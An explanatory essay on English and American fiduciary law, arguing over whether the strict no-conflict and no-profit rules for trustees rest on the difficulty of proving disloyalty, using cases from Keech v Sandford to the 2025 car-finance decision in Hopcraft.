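# Strict no-conflict and no-profit rules as responses to undetectable fiduciary breach

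## Fiduciaries and the facts a court cannot see

A fiduciary is a person who has undertaken to act for someone else, called the principal, and owes them loyalty. Trustees, company directors, business partners, solicitors and many kinds of agent are fiduciaries. Two strict rules apply to them. The no-conflict rule forbids a fiduciary to act without authority where their personal interest conflicts, or may conflict, with their duty to the principal. The no-profit rule forbids a fiduciary to keep a profit made from their position unless the principal gave informed consent or the profit was otherwise authorised. Honesty is no defence under either rule, so a fiduciary who meant well, worked hard and made the principal richer can still have to hand over the gain.

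The UK Supreme Court, in *Hopcraft v Close Bros Ltd* (2025), traced the settled form of the no-profit rule to at least the early eighteenth century, with *Keech v Sandford* (1726) as the best-known authority. Judges and scholars still disagree about why the no-conflict and no-profit rules should be so strict. One explanation is that a judge cannot know a fiduciary's motives or what would otherwise have happened, so a court that tried to catch only real disloyalty would miss much of it. On this view the rules are prophylactic, meaning that they forbid more than the harm they aim to prevent because that harm is hard to prove. If that is right, the case for them should weaken wherever proof becomes easy, and should extend to other agents whose reasons nobody can check.

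### A trustee buys the house

Both rules belong to equity, the body of principles that the English Court of Chancery developed alongside the common law. The same courts now apply equity and the common law together. The standard example of a fiduciary is the trustee. In the simplest trust, a property owner directs a trustee to hold and manage the property for a beneficiary, on terms written in a deed. The trustee controls the property but takes none of the benefit, and needs authorisation even to be paid for the work.

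Suppose a widow leaves her house to an old friend, Mr Poole, to hold on trust for her adult grandson, with power to sell it and invest the money. An independent surveyor values the house at £400,000, and Poole buys it from the trust at that price. Two years later he sells it to a stranger for £460,000.

Poole had a duty as trustee to get the grandson the best price he could, but as buyer he wanted the lowest. He has therefore broken the no-conflict rule, unless the deed or a court allowed the purchase or the grandson agreed to it with full knowledge of the facts. The grandson does not have to show that £400,000 was too little.

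The grandson can also claim the £60,000. An account of profits, which American lawyers often call disgorgement, requires a fiduciary to reveal a profit and pay it to the principal. Unlike compensation, it is available even if the principal suffered no injury, as the American fiduciary-law scholar Frankel notes in the dictionary entry *fiduciary duties*. Under a constructive trust, which the law imposes, the fiduciary holds the gain as the principal's property. Lord Briggs explained in the UK Supreme Court's *Rukhadze v Recovery Partners GP Ltd* (2025) that this trust begins when the fiduciary receives the profit. So if Poole has put the £60,000 into shares, the grandson can claim the shares, and if Poole goes bankrupt, the grandson comes ahead of Poole's ordinary creditors. Although the grandson knew about the profit all along, he can still claim it, because knowing about a profit does not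 amount to agreeing that the trustee may keep it.

### What a more lenient judge would have to find out

If a court let Poole keep his gain when he had in fact been loyal, the judge would first have to find out why he sold. He may have sold because the roof was failing and the grandson needed money for university, or because he had wanted the house for years. If both are true, the judge has to decide whether Poole would have sold that spring had he not wanted the house. His letters to the surveyor won't settle this, because he would have mentioned the roof either way.

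Poole may also have known something the surveyor did not. If a neighbour had told him that she would pay well above the market to join the two gardens, £400,000 was a fair price on the surveyor's information but too low given what Poole knew. In *Ex parte Lacey* (1802), a case about a trustee's purchase of trust property, the Lord Chancellor, Lord Eldon, called it "utterly impossible to examine upon satisfactory evidence", in 99 cases out of 100, whether the trustee had made an advantage. The figure was his impression rather than a count. Licht (2017), in *Lord Eldon Redux*, quotes the reason he gave in the same case, that a court "can never be sure" that a trustee has passed on to the beneficiary everything the trustee has learned.

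Last, the judge would need to know what would have happened had the fiduciary behaved differently. A trustee who did not want the house for himself might have sold it on the open market for £400,000, sold it to the neighbour for £430,000, or mended the roof, waited two years and sold it for £460,000. None of these sales took place, so the judge has no contract or bank entry to read. The price Poole paid is weak evidence of whether he was loyal because, as Frankel says of fiduciary services generally, results often fail to reveal quality. A defendant may lose although the lawyer performed brilliantly, and years may pass before anyone discovers that a will is faulty.

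Under the strict rules, the judge can ignore nearly all of these hidden facts. The judge needs to know only whether Poole was the trustee and whether he bought the property, which the trust deed and the land register show. One hidden fact still matters if Poole claims that the grandson consented, because consent counts only if Poole disclosed everything material, and that depends on what he knew. But since Poole is the one relying on the consent, any doubt is resolved against him.

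### Observable, verifiable and costly to prove

Economists who study contracts call a fact observable if the parties themselves can see it, and verifiable if someone can prove it to a court. In his Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Hart (2017) describes models in which both parties can see what their contract left out but cannot make every important action enforceable in advance. His example is a power plant built beside a coal mine. The two firms may be able to specify the plant's location in a contract, but may not be able to specify that the plant choose a boiler suited to that mine's coal.

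The grandson is worse off than either firm. He never learned what the neighbour said or why Poole chose the spring, so he has nothing to tell a judge, even one who would believe him. Licht makes the same distinction in fiduciary law, between information that the principal lacks and information about a breach that a court cannot obtain. Poole's motive is hidden from both the grandson and the court.

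Money is easier to verify. In one of the financing models that Hart surveys, an investor can verify a firm's monetary returns and claim a share of them, while the manager's private satisfactions, such as pursuing a vision for the company, are not transferable. An account of profits also deals only with money, so it covers the £60,000 but not what Poole felt about the house. However, it works only if somebody finds the money, and in another of Hart's models the manager can take it.

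"Unverifiable" also covers both facts that could be proved with more time, money or record-keeping and facts that no procedure could prove, and the difference matters for the strict rules. Lind and Nyström (2007), in *"Observable" and "verifiable"*, argue that almost no facts are of the second kind. They discuss an example from the economics literature, the effort of a university teacher, which colleagues can supposedly see but a court cannot. A professor hires two teachers for identical courses and concludes that one worked much harder, because that teacher updated the syllabus and handouts and consulted colleagues, while the other took exam questions from another university's website. A court could examine most of that evidence too, and a professor who expected a dispute could have kept computer logs from the start. Lind and Nyström conclude that when the parties can observe something but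 later cannot prove it, they chose not to spend the time or money that proof required.

Some legal scholars point out that civil courts decide on the balance of probabilities, so evidence has to make one account more likely than the other, not certain. A fact can be verifiable in principle even when the case is close, just as length can be measured even when two sticks are nearly equal.

This certainly applies to what Poole knew. The neighbour can testify, the estate agent may have notes, and the deed could have required Poole to log every approach about the house. This is ordinary evidence, though it is expensive to gather and some of it will have been lost. The counterfactual is harder to establish, because a log cannot show what an uninvited buyer would have bid. Valuers can still narrow the range, and the losing side in *Rukhadze* argued that courts routinely construct counterfactuals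 when they assess losses in contract and tort.

Motive is the hardest of these facts to prove. The teacher's effort became provable because hard work and idleness left different evidence, but a loyal sale and a selfish sale at the surveyor's figure may leave the same evidence. If Poole had both reasons, he may not know which moved him. Courts do sometimes find bad faith. The trial judge in *Rukhadze* found that the individual defendants had resigned in bad faith to take over a business opportunity, after disparaging their own side to the client. Conduct like that leaves evidence of motive. The argument from hidden facts is much stronger for a trustee who quietly pays a plausible price, and it does not show that judges can never discover why anyone acted.

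### Car dealers and the undertaking of loyalty

These strict rules apply only when the relationship is fiduciary. In *Hopcraft*, the UK Supreme Court decided whether car dealers who arrange finance for their customers are fiduciaries, and the answer affected a very large number of ordinary purchases.

In a typical car-finance deal, the customer agrees a price for a car and the dealer obtains a hire-purchase offer from one of a panel of lenders. The lender buys the car from the dealer, hires it to the customer for monthly payments, usually with an option to buy at the end, and pays the dealer a commission for the introduction. Ms Hopcraft, a 22-year-old student nurse, acquired a second-hand Fiat 500 this way in January 2014. Her lender, Close Brothers, paid the dealer a commission of £183.26, and nobody told her. She and two other customers sued their lenders, arguing that the commissions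 were bribes, or else secret profits that the dealers took as fiduciaries with the lenders' dishonest assistance. The Court of Appeal found for all three in October 2024, but on 1 August 2025 the Supreme Court reversed that decision on both bribery and breach of fiduciary duty.

The customers could see no more than Poole's beneficiary could. One of them, Mr Wrench, bought a BMW from a dealer who could set the interest rate anywhere from 3.25% to 8.25%. The dealer chose 4.32% and earned a commission of £408.98, part of which depended on how far the rate exceeded the minimum. Mr Wrench could not tell whose interests that choice served. The Supreme Court accepted that dealers typically know far more about consumer finance than their customers do, and that customers may depend on them to some degree, but held that this does not make a dealer a fiduciary.

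Fiduciary duties arise when someone undertakes responsibility for managing another's property or affairs, and knows or ought to appreciate that the other will expect loyalty. The test is objective, so a person can give this undertaking without thinking about fiduciary law. Trustees, directors and partners give it by accepting the role. Outside such roles, a court looks at the contract, the parties' conduct and the commercial setting. A householder may trust a plumber to do the job properly, and a diner may take a wine waiter's advice, without expecting the plumber or waiter to stop acting for a business. The court treated a principal's vulnerability as a consequence of the fiduciary's undertaking, not as a reason for finding one.

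Hidden facts may explain why the rules are so strict once somebody has promised loyalty, but they cannot explain who is subject to the rules, since sellers of all kinds also have private reasons and knowledge.

Counsel for the customers argued that dealer and customer were opponents while they negotiated the price of the car, but that once they had agreed it they were on the same side against the lender, and the duty of loyalty began. The court thought this unrealistic, because a customer who needed credit would not take the car until the finance was acceptable, and until then the dealer might have to cut the price to save the sale. The dealer remained a seller with its own interests throughout. Some dealers had said they would look for the most suitable package, but a promise to find a good deal, even a contractually enforceable one, is not a promise to put one's own profit aside. The court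 allowed that the outcome might differ for a service that only a person who puts their own interests aside could sensibly provide.

Ms Hopcraft's claim failed because the dealer was not her fiduciary. The trial judge had found that she doubted whether hearing about the commission would have changed her decision to get the car. If the dealer had been her fiduciary, that doubt would not have been a defence, and without her informed consent the dealer would have owed her the £183.26 commission.

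The third customer, a factory supervisor named Mr Johnson, won on a different ground. Section 140A of the Consumer Credit Act 1974 lets a court intervene where the relationship between lender and borrower is unfair, and once the borrower alleges unfairness the lender has to disprove it. The UK Supreme Court's press summary of *Hopcraft* (2025) sets out how the judges weighed his case. The commission, £1,650.95, was 25% of the sum he borrowed and 55% of the total charge for credit. His paperwork gave the impression that the dealer was choosing from a panel of lenders, but his lender had first refusal on the dealer's business. He had read none of the documents, which counted against him, though the judges doubted how far a lender could expect an unsophisticated customer to read them. They held the relationship unfair and awarded him the amount of the commission with interest. Non-disclosure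 alone would not necessarily have been enough. The size of the payment counted heavily in his favour, whereas under the no-profit rule it would not have affected liability.

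## Keech v Sandford and why Chancery banned trustees' deals instead of judging them

The judges in *Hopcraft* had to decide whether car dealers were fiduciaries, but in *Keech v Sandford*, three centuries earlier, everyone agreed that Sandford was a trustee. He had taken for himself a lease that his beneficiary apparently could not have had, and the Lord Chancellor had to decide whether he could keep it.

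### The lease of the market

According to the printed report of *Keech v Sandford* (1726), a man left his lease of a market's profits by will to a trustee, to hold for a child. Before the lease ran out, the trustee asked the landlord to renew it for the child, and the landlord refused. A landlord could normally seize a defaulting tenant's goods, but this lease covered only the market's profits, so there would be nothing to seize. The landlord would have to rely on the tenant's promise to pay, and a child could not give a binding one. The trustee then took a new lease in his own name. The child sued for the lease and the profits the trustee had made from it.

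Sandford's side accepted that a trustee who renews a lease normally holds the new one for the beneficiary. They argued that this case was different because there was clear proof that the landlord had refused to renew the lease for the child. If so, the child had lost nothing. If Sandford had stood aside, the old lease would have expired and the landlord could have let the market to a stranger.

Lord King, the Lord Chancellor, ruled for the child even though the landlord had refused to grant the child a new lease. He did not say that Sandford had committed fraud, but he thought Sandford should have let the lease run out rather than take it. He admitted that it might seem hard for the trustee to be "the only person of all mankind who might not have the lease". But he reasoned that if trustees could take a lease whenever a landlord refused to renew it for the beneficiary, "few trust estates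 would be renewed" for beneficiaries. He ordered Sandford to transfer the lease to the child and to account for the profits since the renewal, with Sandford indemnified against liability under the lease.

### Doubts about the landlord's refusal

The surviving pleadings make the landlord's refusal look less certain. Hicks (2010), in *The Remedial Principle of Keech v. Sandford Reconsidered*, quotes a defendant's statement that the landlord had often declared he would not have given the child a lease "had she applied for the same", and that as far as the defendant knew she never had. (In the printed report the child is a boy.) The pleadings also mention a payment, which Hicks thinks may have had an innocent explanation. Getzler (2019), in *Fiduciary Principles in English Common Law*, is more suspicious. He says the pleadings suggest that the landlord had business ventures with Sandford, had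 received favours shortly before the case, and had refused the child corruptly. If so, the court heard perjured evidence.

Lord King probably never looked into whether Sandford was honest. Hicks points out that it made no difference to the result, and that Chancery preferred to avoid ruling on a defendant's morals where it could. Lord King's remark about fraud was therefore not a finding that Sandford was honest.

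If the landlord's refusal was a sham, Sandford took a lease that the child would otherwise have had. Even if it was genuine, the landlord might have accepted a lease to Sandford as trustee, with his own promise to pay, and Lord King's order produced much the same arrangement. Historians who have studied the pleadings still cannot say what the landlord would have done. A judge who allowed the defence that the child had lost nothing would have had to decide that question on the evidence of two men who may have been in business together.

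### Lord Macclesfield and the South Sea losses

Lord King took office after a scandal in which his predecessor, Lord Macclesfield, had let Chancery officials speculate with funds held by the court. Getzler thinks they were probably trying to recover what they had paid Macclesfield for their posts. They lost the funds when South Sea Company shares collapsed in 1720. The losses included the fortune of a mentally disturbed duchess, which was under the court's protection. Her family organised Macclesfield's impeachment, and he went to prison and had to repay the losses himself.

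In 1718 Macclesfield had also ruled that a trustee who invested trust money at a profit could keep the profit, because he would have had to bear any loss. Getzler sees *Keech* as setting the opposite rule and suggests that Macclesfield's disgrace "may have helped" bring about the change.

The evidence for this is circumstantial. The dates fit and the two rulings point in opposite directions, but Lord King did not mention Macclesfield or the crash in his reported judgment. The rule about leases was not new either. Chancery had held in *Holt v Holt* (1670) that an executor who renewed a lease did so for the beneficiary, which helps to explain why Sandford's side conceded the general principle. Macclesfield's rule about investments also survived *Keech*. Hicks lists decisions from 1740 and 1743 that recognised it, and later Chancellors began to condemn it only in the 1780s. The scandal may well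 have made Lord King less patient with trustees who profited from their position, but if he meant to abolish Macclesfield's rule, the judges who followed him did not understand his decision that way.

### A rule about leases or a rule about trustees

Hicks connects the decision with the way landlords renewed leases at the time. Statutes limited the length of the leases that Church bodies, charities and the Crown could grant, so their tenants depended on renewal. Tenants had no legal right to a new lease, but these landlords nearly always preferred the sitting tenant, and the courts came to treat the expectation of renewal as an interest worth protecting. A new lease could then be seen as the fruit of the old one, and so as belonging to the old lease's owner. Lord King may have found this reasoning natural, since his uncle and mentor was the philosopher John Locke, who had written influentially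 about property and its fruits.

On this reading, the child got the new lease because it grew out of the old one, and the case has little to do with whether a court can detect disloyalty. Read this way, the case also gives much less support to claims for profits that a fiduciary makes from something the principal never owned.

The property reading explains why Sandford's side conceded so much, but it fits Lord King's stated reason badly. He spoke of what trustees would do if he let Sandford keep the lease, which would be irrelevant if the lease already belonged to the child as fruit. Hicks also notes that private landlords were under no such limits on the length of leases, and the customary right did not apply to their tenants, although those landlords also seldom refused to renew. Still, the judgment is only a few lines long, and a nineteenth-century guide to the law reports condemned both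 volumes that carry it, so no theory can rely heavily on its wording.

Getzler calls the judgment "a kind of Rorschach test" for theories of fiduciary law. He reads Lord King as presuming that any profit from a trustee's office was a potential fraud, because a trustee could so easily deny doing harm and hide the evidence of it. The general principle took a long time to emerge. Getzler finds that courts rarely cited *Keech* over the next eighty years, although they extended similar discipline to partners, auctioneers and others. According to Hicks, the first attempt to derive a general fiduciary principle from the case came in 1795.

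### What Lord Hardwicke and Lord Eldon thought a trustee could hide

A later Chancellor, Lord Hardwicke, made the argument from hidden facts explicit in *Whelpdale v Cookson* (1747). A creditor had sued executors and trustees who had bought part of the estate at auction. Lord Hardwicke refused to let the purchase stand unless the creditors chose to accept it. He said a trustee could not rely on the lack of proof of fraud, "as it is in his own power to conceal it". The hidden fact he had in mind was the fraud itself, along with the possibility that the trustee had paid too little.

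Four years earlier, if a manuscript account is accurate, Lord Hardwicke had said that a trustee could buy at a public auction when everything else was fair. An auction lets strangers bid openly against the trustee, but the trustee who sells also chooses the date and decides what the bidders learn about the property. Lord Eldon later reasoned that auctions should be treated like other sales because the auctioneer works for the seller.

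Not every judge accepted so strict a rule. In *Whichcote v Lawrence*, Lord Rosslyn said that nobody would ever question a trustee's purchase unless the trustee had gained by it. Lord Eldon himself had argued for leniency as a barrister, when he was senior counsel for the losing side in *York Buildings v Mackenzie* (1795). In that case, a solicitor handling the sale of an insolvent company's assets bought some of its land and developed it at great profit. The House of Lords made the solicitor give up the land.

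Seven years later, as Lord Chancellor, Eldon rejected Lord Rosslyn's view in *Ex parte Lacey*. The buyer was an assignee in bankruptcy, a person who takes over a bankrupt's property and sells it for the creditors. Besides the remark about 99 cases in 100, Getzler quotes an example from Eldon's judgment. A trustee discovers through his position that there is a valuable coal mine under the land, keeps this to himself, and makes a contract with the beneficiary. If he later denies having known, Eldon asked, "how can the Court try that against that denial?" The hidden fact is what the trustee knew, as it would be if Mr Poole had kept the neighbour's offer to himself.

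Eldon ordered a new sale, starting at the price the assignee had paid, and if nobody bid more, the assignee's purchase would stand. This let the court learn whether the property would fetch more without deciding what the assignee had known or whether he was honest. The test was imperfect because values change between sales, and nobody will bid for coal that the trustee is still keeping secret. But the creditors could not do worse than the original price. Where a trustee had already resold the property, a judge could take the profit instead. In *Randall v Errington*, a trustee had paid a full price at a fair auction and later sold part of the property at a profit. The court made him account for that profit and reopened the sale of the rest.

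The buyer in *Ex parte James* (1803) was the solicitor in a bankruptcy. Eldon did not rely on any unfairness or low price. He was again worried about the buyer's knowledge, and in particular whether the solicitor had passed on what he had learned at the creditors' expense. In a passage that Licht quotes, Eldon called this a question "no Court can discuss with competent sufficiency or safety to the parties". Such purchases had to be set aside "however honest the circumstances", because in most cases no court could establish the truth. His pessimism came partly from his own court's procedure. Langbein points out in *Questioning the Trust Law Duty of Loyalty* (2005) that witnesses there answered written questions and nobody cross-examined them at a trial.

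In *Ex parte Bennett* (1805), another bankruptcy case, Eldon applied the rule to the solicitor and one of the commissioners, whether they bid for themselves or for someone else. This time he was concerned with honesty. If the court allowed trustees to buy in honest cases, they could also buy in cases that only looked honest, because the court could not reliably tell the two apart from witnesses' evidence. He added that people rarely bargain as hard against themselves as a seller should against a buyer. Outsiders also struggle to see how hard a trustee tried to get a good price, but here Eldon was moving from what a court can discover to how self-interest affects a trustee.

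### Chancellor Kent brings the argument to New York

American courts adopted this reasoning through *Davoue v Fanning* (1816), a New York Court of Chancery case. A will had provided for the sale of land at public auction to pay legacies to the testator's children. Henry Fanning, the only executor who acted, sold some of the land to raise his wife's legacy, and arranged beforehand for someone to buy it for her. He argued that the auction was public, the price fair and the sale honest, and that his wife was a beneficiary.

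Chancellor James Kent held that another beneficiary could have the sale set aside without showing any loss. He reasoned that Fanning might have made a good bargain at the estate's expense, possibly by fraud, and that the beneficiary might still be unable to prove it. Kent would not accept even a limited inquiry. He criticised an English judge who had endorsed the strict rule but then asked an official to find out whether a resale would benefit the children concerned. "There was hazard in the inquiry", Kent wrote. In his later *Commentaries on American Law*, which Langbein quotes, he described the fraud that the rule guards against as "inaccessible to the eye of the court". The modern self-dealing rule, under which a beneficiary can set aside a trustee's purchase however fair the price, descends from these cases.

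### Temptation as a separate reason

Kent's second reason, in the same passage, was to remove the trustee from temptation. The best-known version comes from *Bray v Ford* (1896), where Lord Herschell said that, human nature being what it is, a fiduciary is in danger of being "swayed by interest rather than by duty". McClean's *The Theoretical Basis of the Trustee's Duty of Loyalty* points out that *Bray* was a libel case. The House of Lords ordered a new trial because of a misdirection at the first, and Lord Herschell did not explain his remark further.

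Licht separates the argument from temptation, about what a trustee is likely to do, from the argument from hidden facts, about what anyone can find out about it. Licht holds that selfishness alone cannot explain the strict rules, because trustees can exploit their position only when beneficiaries and judges know less than they do. Hidden facts alone cannot explain the rules either, because a court would have little need to know about the coal if no trustee ever put his own interests first. Counsel for the winning side in *York Buildings* had relied on both arguments, saying that temptation was dangerous where "the security against discovery" was great.

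The two arguments lead to different results when the evidence is good. Suppose Mr Poole had recorded every conversation about the house, and the records showed that nobody else had wanted it. A court worried only about hidden facts would have much less reason to ignore the records. A court worried about temptation could still object that Poole, once he hoped to buy the house, may have stopped looking for other buyers without noticing. It could also object that a trustee who expects to be allowed to buy will begin to think like a buyer.

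Lord King's few lines in *Keech* fit either the argument that trustees would give in to temptation or the argument that nobody could tell when they had. A trustee who hopes to have the lease himself may ask the landlord half-heartedly and be glad of a refusal. But a determined request can end in the same refusal, so a court with clear proof of the landlord's answer still does not know how the trustee asked. McClean thinks the decision could have rested on the no-profit rule or the no-conflict rule, and that Lord King's opening sentence points to a conflict of interest. That sentence does not show which of the two arguments made the conflict matter. Kent doubted that any later case put the rule and its policy more clearly than *Keech*. The rule is clear, but Lord King said only that the consequence of relaxing it was "very obvious". The evidence that hidden facts lay behind the ban comes from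 Hardwicke, Eldon and Kent, though Eldon and Kent also relied on temptation.

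## The self-dealing rule, the fair-dealing rule and the ways out

Eldon limited his ban in *Ex parte Lacey*, where he said that a trustee could buy from his beneficiary but not from himself. Modern courts still draw that line, and lawyers usually cite *Tito v Waddell (No 2)* (1977) for it. In that case the English judge Sir Robert Megarry distinguished the self-dealing rule, which applies when a trustee buys trust property, from the fair-dealing rule, which applies when a trustee buys a beneficiary's own interest in that property. The High Court of Australia described the same distinction in *Clay v Clay* (2001).

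| | Self-dealing rule | Fair-dealing rule |
|---|---|---|
| What the trustee buys | Trust property, from the trust | A beneficiary's interest, from that beneficiary |
| What the beneficiary must show | That the trustee bought it | That the trustee bought it |
| What the trustee may prove in defence | Authority or informed consent, but not a fair price | Full disclosure, a fair and honest deal, and no advantage taken of the position |
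| What the court does | Sets the sale aside if any beneficiary asks | Sets the sale aside if the trustee's proof fails |

Megarry thought that liability under either rule came from a disability rather than a breach of duty. On that view, a trustee lacks the power to make such a purchase binding, and the court can undo it without finding that anyone did wrong.

### One house under both rules

The self-dealing rule applied when Mr Poole sold the trust's house to himself for £400,000. The grandson could have the sale undone, which would return the house to the trust and the £400,000 to Poole.

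Suppose instead that Poole had paid the grandson £400,000 for his rights under the trust. Poole already held the legal title, so he would own the house outright. The house and the money would end up in the same hands as in the previous example, but the grandson would have had to agree to the sale. If the grandson later challenged it, Poole could defend it by proving that he had told the grandson about the neighbour who wanted to join the gardens, and that the price was fair in light of her interest. A dated letter might be enough. Poole would lose if the evidence left the judge unsure whether he had mentioned her.

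The softer rule makes sense if the grandson can bargain. Once he knows what Poole knows, he can refuse, hold out for more, or ring the neighbour himself. The judge also has less to reconstruct. The grandson chose when to sell and at what price, so Poole's reasons for selling that spring no longer matter.

But the judge still has to find out what Poole knew. Eldon's trustee who kept the coal mine secret was making a contract with his beneficiary, so a fair-dealing defence depends on the same fact that Eldon thought no court could try. Putting the burden of proof on the trustee settles the doubtful cases, but it doesn't catch a trustee who lies well. If judges can accept that risk when the trustee buys from the beneficiary, the difficulty of proof cannot be the whole reason for refusing to examine whether the deal was fair when he buys from the trust. The line between the two rules depends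 at least as much on whether somebody other than the trustee agreed to sell.

The treatment of spouses supports the same conclusion. Maitland Chambers' *The Newgate Stud Co & Newgate Stud Farm LLC v Anthony Penfold* (2004) summarises a dispute over racehorses in which the court set out what would have followed if the companies had sold directly to the fiduciary's wife. The fair-dealing approach would apply if she bought for herself, and the fiduciary would have to justify the sale, but the self-dealing rule would apply if she bought as his nominee, meaning on his behalf. The price is equally easy to check in both cases, and what the fiduciary knew is equally hard to discover.

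Edelman (2013), in *Understanding the "Self Dealing" Rule in Equity*, argues that a sale needs two parties, so a trustee who sells to himself has made no sale at all. On this view, the rule has nothing to do with evidence, and what the trustee knew is irrelevant. This explanation is tidy but fits poorly with the remedies. Eldon's order in *Lacey* left the assignee bound by his purchase if nobody bid more at the resale, and it is hard to see how he could be bound by a sale that never took place.

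Edelman also reports doubts about the name of the fair-dealing rule. Conaglen (2006), in *A Re-Appraisal of the Fiduciary Self-Dealing and Fair-Dealing Rules*, argued that the rule applies the ordinary rules on conflict and profit and is not about substantive fairness. If so, a low price would matter mainly as a sign that the beneficiary lacked information.

### Holder v Holder

English judges questioned Eldon's view of evidence most directly in *Holder v Holder*, which the Court of Appeal decided in 1967 but lawyers usually date to 1968, the year it was reported. Frank Holder, who owned two farms in Gloucester, died in August 1959. His will named his widow, a daughter and his younger son Victor as executors, and left the proceeds of the farms equally to his ten children. Victor already farmed the land as a tenant, part of it jointly with a brother-in-law.

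Over the next year Victor signed some insurance papers and nine cheques to pay his father's debts. By April 1960 his family could see that he wanted the farms. He took separate legal advice and in August signed a document that renounced the executorship and stated that he had not meddled in the estate. He then offered £30,000 for the farms, which the family thought too little. His mother and sister, acting as executors without him, had a valuer set reserve prices totalling £31,000, then put the farms up for auction in July 1961. All the family members then in England attended, as did some outsiders. Victor bid through his solicitor and bought both farms for £32,500. The trial judge found this a good price for land with sitting tenants, though considerably less than the farms would have fetched empty.

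Victor's elder brother, also called Frank, lived rent-free in one of the farmhouses. At the auction Frank's solicitor objected to selling the farms subject to the tenancies, but Frank raised no further objection. When Victor was slow to complete the purchase, Frank pressed the executors to forfeit Victor's deposit. ICLR's entry for *Holder v Holder* (1968) also lists a payment to Frank as a beneficiary before anyone argued that Victor was disqualified from buying. Frank sued in January 1964, about a year and a half after completion.

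Victor's side conceded that the cheques and papers had made his renunciation ineffective, so in law he was still an executor when he bid. The trial judge therefore applied the self-dealing rule. He ordered inquiries to fix a reserve price for a new auction, at which Victor could not bid. Unless the farms could be resold for more than Victor's price, he would keep them and still have to pay for them.

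The Court of Appeal let Victor's purchase stand. The judges thought the concession was wrong, but held that Frank would lose even if Victor had still been an executor, because Frank had acquiesced in the sale and the rule should not apply on these facts. Lord Justice Harman stressed that Victor had never really acted as executor and had no part in arranging the sale. He had learned what he knew about the farms as a tenant before his father died. The other children knew he meant to buy and had never looked to him to protect their interests.

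Lord Justices Danckwerts and Sachs went further and doubted whether Eldon's reason for the strict rule was still valid. Danckwerts quoted an earlier judge's remark that a person's state of mind is "as much a fact as the state of his digestion", and added that judges make findings about knowledge and intentions almost daily.

He was right that courts make such findings, but that does not show how often the findings are correct, and Eldon was worried about a trustee who had left no evidence of wrongdoing. *Holder* did not test the point, since Victor had gained no special knowledge as executor and the valuer and auctioneer had worked for other people. Edelman objects that even these facts were arguably irrelevant, because Victor had accepted the office and so held title to the farms he was buying. McClean found the judges' reasoning attractive but expected later courts to treat the case as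 decided on its special facts.

### Permission from the settlor or the beneficiary

The first way for a trustee to buy safely is to have permission from the settlor, the person who created the trust. The widow could have written into her deed that Poole might buy the house at an independent valuation. But she would have been judging Poole and the terms in general, probably years ahead, without knowing the price or anything about the neighbour. Langbein notes that American courts will even infer permission when a settlor knowingly appoints someone with a conflict, such as a relative who is also a beneficiary. He also points out that a settlor who has died, unlike an agent's principal, cannot consider each proposed deal as it comes up.

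Courts may read the permission narrowly. In *Wright v Morgan* (1926), which McClean recounts, a will gave one son, Harry, first refusal on land at an independently fixed price. Harry sold this right to his brother Douglas, who was also a trustee, and Douglas bought the land. The Privy Council set the purchase aside. A valuer could fix the price, but a trustee who wanted the land could still influence the date of sale and the time for payment. The testator had accepted that risk only for Harry.

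Some trust deeds contain an exoneration clause, which excuses a trustee from liability. *Self Dealing Trustees and the Exoneration Clause* (2020) calls this perhaps the only way round New York's "no further inquiry" rule, under which courts refuse to examine the merits of a trustee's conflicted transaction. That claim best fits a trustee who has already done the deal, because the article also cites a 1969 New York decision upholding a purchase that a court had approved beforehand.

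A beneficiary who gives informed consent checks the actual deal, usually before it happens, but mostly on information from the trustee. *Purchase of Trust Property by a Trustee* (1961), an article in the *Melbourne University Law Review*, lists what a trustee who relies on consent must prove. He must have disclosed every fact he knew about the property's value, and perhaps those he ought to have known. The beneficiaries must have had independent advice, the price must have been the full value, and the trustee must not have exploited special knowledge. These conditions are so close to the fair-dealing defence that which way Poole arranged the purchase may make little difference for a sole adult beneficiary like the grandson.

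The difference grows when there are several beneficiaries. Young children and the unborn cannot consent, and one adult's consent does not bind another. American law now lets parents consent for their children in some circumstances. Consent is also easily invalidated. In the *Newgate* case, the fiduciary got permission to bid for one of the horses, but the court gave it no effect because he had not disclosed all the material facts.

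### Asking the court first

If the beneficiaries cannot or do not consent, the trustee can ask a court to approve the purchase in advance. Sir Richard Arden, then Master of the Rolls, described the procedure in *Campbell v Walker* (1800). A trustee who was ready to pay £1,000 when nobody else would give more than £500 could apply for permission to buy. The court would look at the circumstances, ask who was running the sale, and find out whether a better sale was possible. If satisfied, it would have someone else draw up the sale particulars and let the trustee bid.

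In *Farmer v Dean* (1863) an estate had failed to sell at auction, and no outsider would pay the price at which the trustees had withdrawn it. One of the trustees was willing to, and the court allowed him to buy. But approval is much harder to get if adult beneficiaries object. In a New Zealand case of 1945, *Throp v Trustees, Executors and Agency Co*, a trustee offered £35,000 for a sheep station that had attracted no bids at auction. Well-informed witnesses called the price adequate, but his two sisters argued that his own mismanagement had reduced the station's value and that it was a bad time to sell. The judge refused approval because nothing required a sale at that time, and approval would in effect have forced the sisters to sell their shares to a trustee. He left the brother free to apply again later and ordered him to pay the costs.

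American courts approve a trustee's purchase in advance if it is in the beneficiary's best interest. Under the self-dealing rule, a judge will not consider that question once the purchase has gone through. In *Davoue v Fanning*, Chancellor Kent let a beneficiary undo a completed sale without showing any loss, but said that a trustee could buy "safely" by first applying to the court, which would examine the case.

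The timing can justify some of this difference. Before a sale, a judge can have the house advertised to see what buyers would bid, but two years later the judge can only hear valuers argue about what it would have fetched. An early application also lets the court take the sale out of the trustee's hands, so his motives affect fewer decisions. Beneficiaries hear of the plan while they can still look for another buyer, which matters because many would never discover a completed purchase. If a trustee could defend the purchase on its merits afterwards, he would have less reason to apply and could wait to see whether anyone noticed.

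None of this reveals the coal mine, since a trustee who hides it from the beneficiaries can also hide it from the judge. Advance approval works better when the price is uncertain than when the trustee has secret knowledge.

Danckwerts and Sachs saw no reason why a court should not approve a clear case retrospectively. Langbein wants a looser rule, but thinks that approving a completed purchase would be incompatible with "no further inquiry". Retrospective approval would lose the practical advantages of an early application, because the judge could no longer put the house on the market and the trustee would not have had to tell anyone before buying. But it would help an honest trustee who did not know he had to apply, or had no time to. Langbein admits that applications are slow, public and expensive, and that a buyer's offer may lapse before the court decides. For a cheap property, the cost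 of applying could exceed the gain.

### Exceptions for banks and trust companies

Institutional trustees need permission so often that case-by-case approval would be unworkable. A bank that acts as trustee must keep the trust's cash somewhere, and the strict rule would require it to use a competitor. American legislatures have therefore approved whole classes of conflicted transactions in advance, relying on general information about the business without seeing any particular deal.

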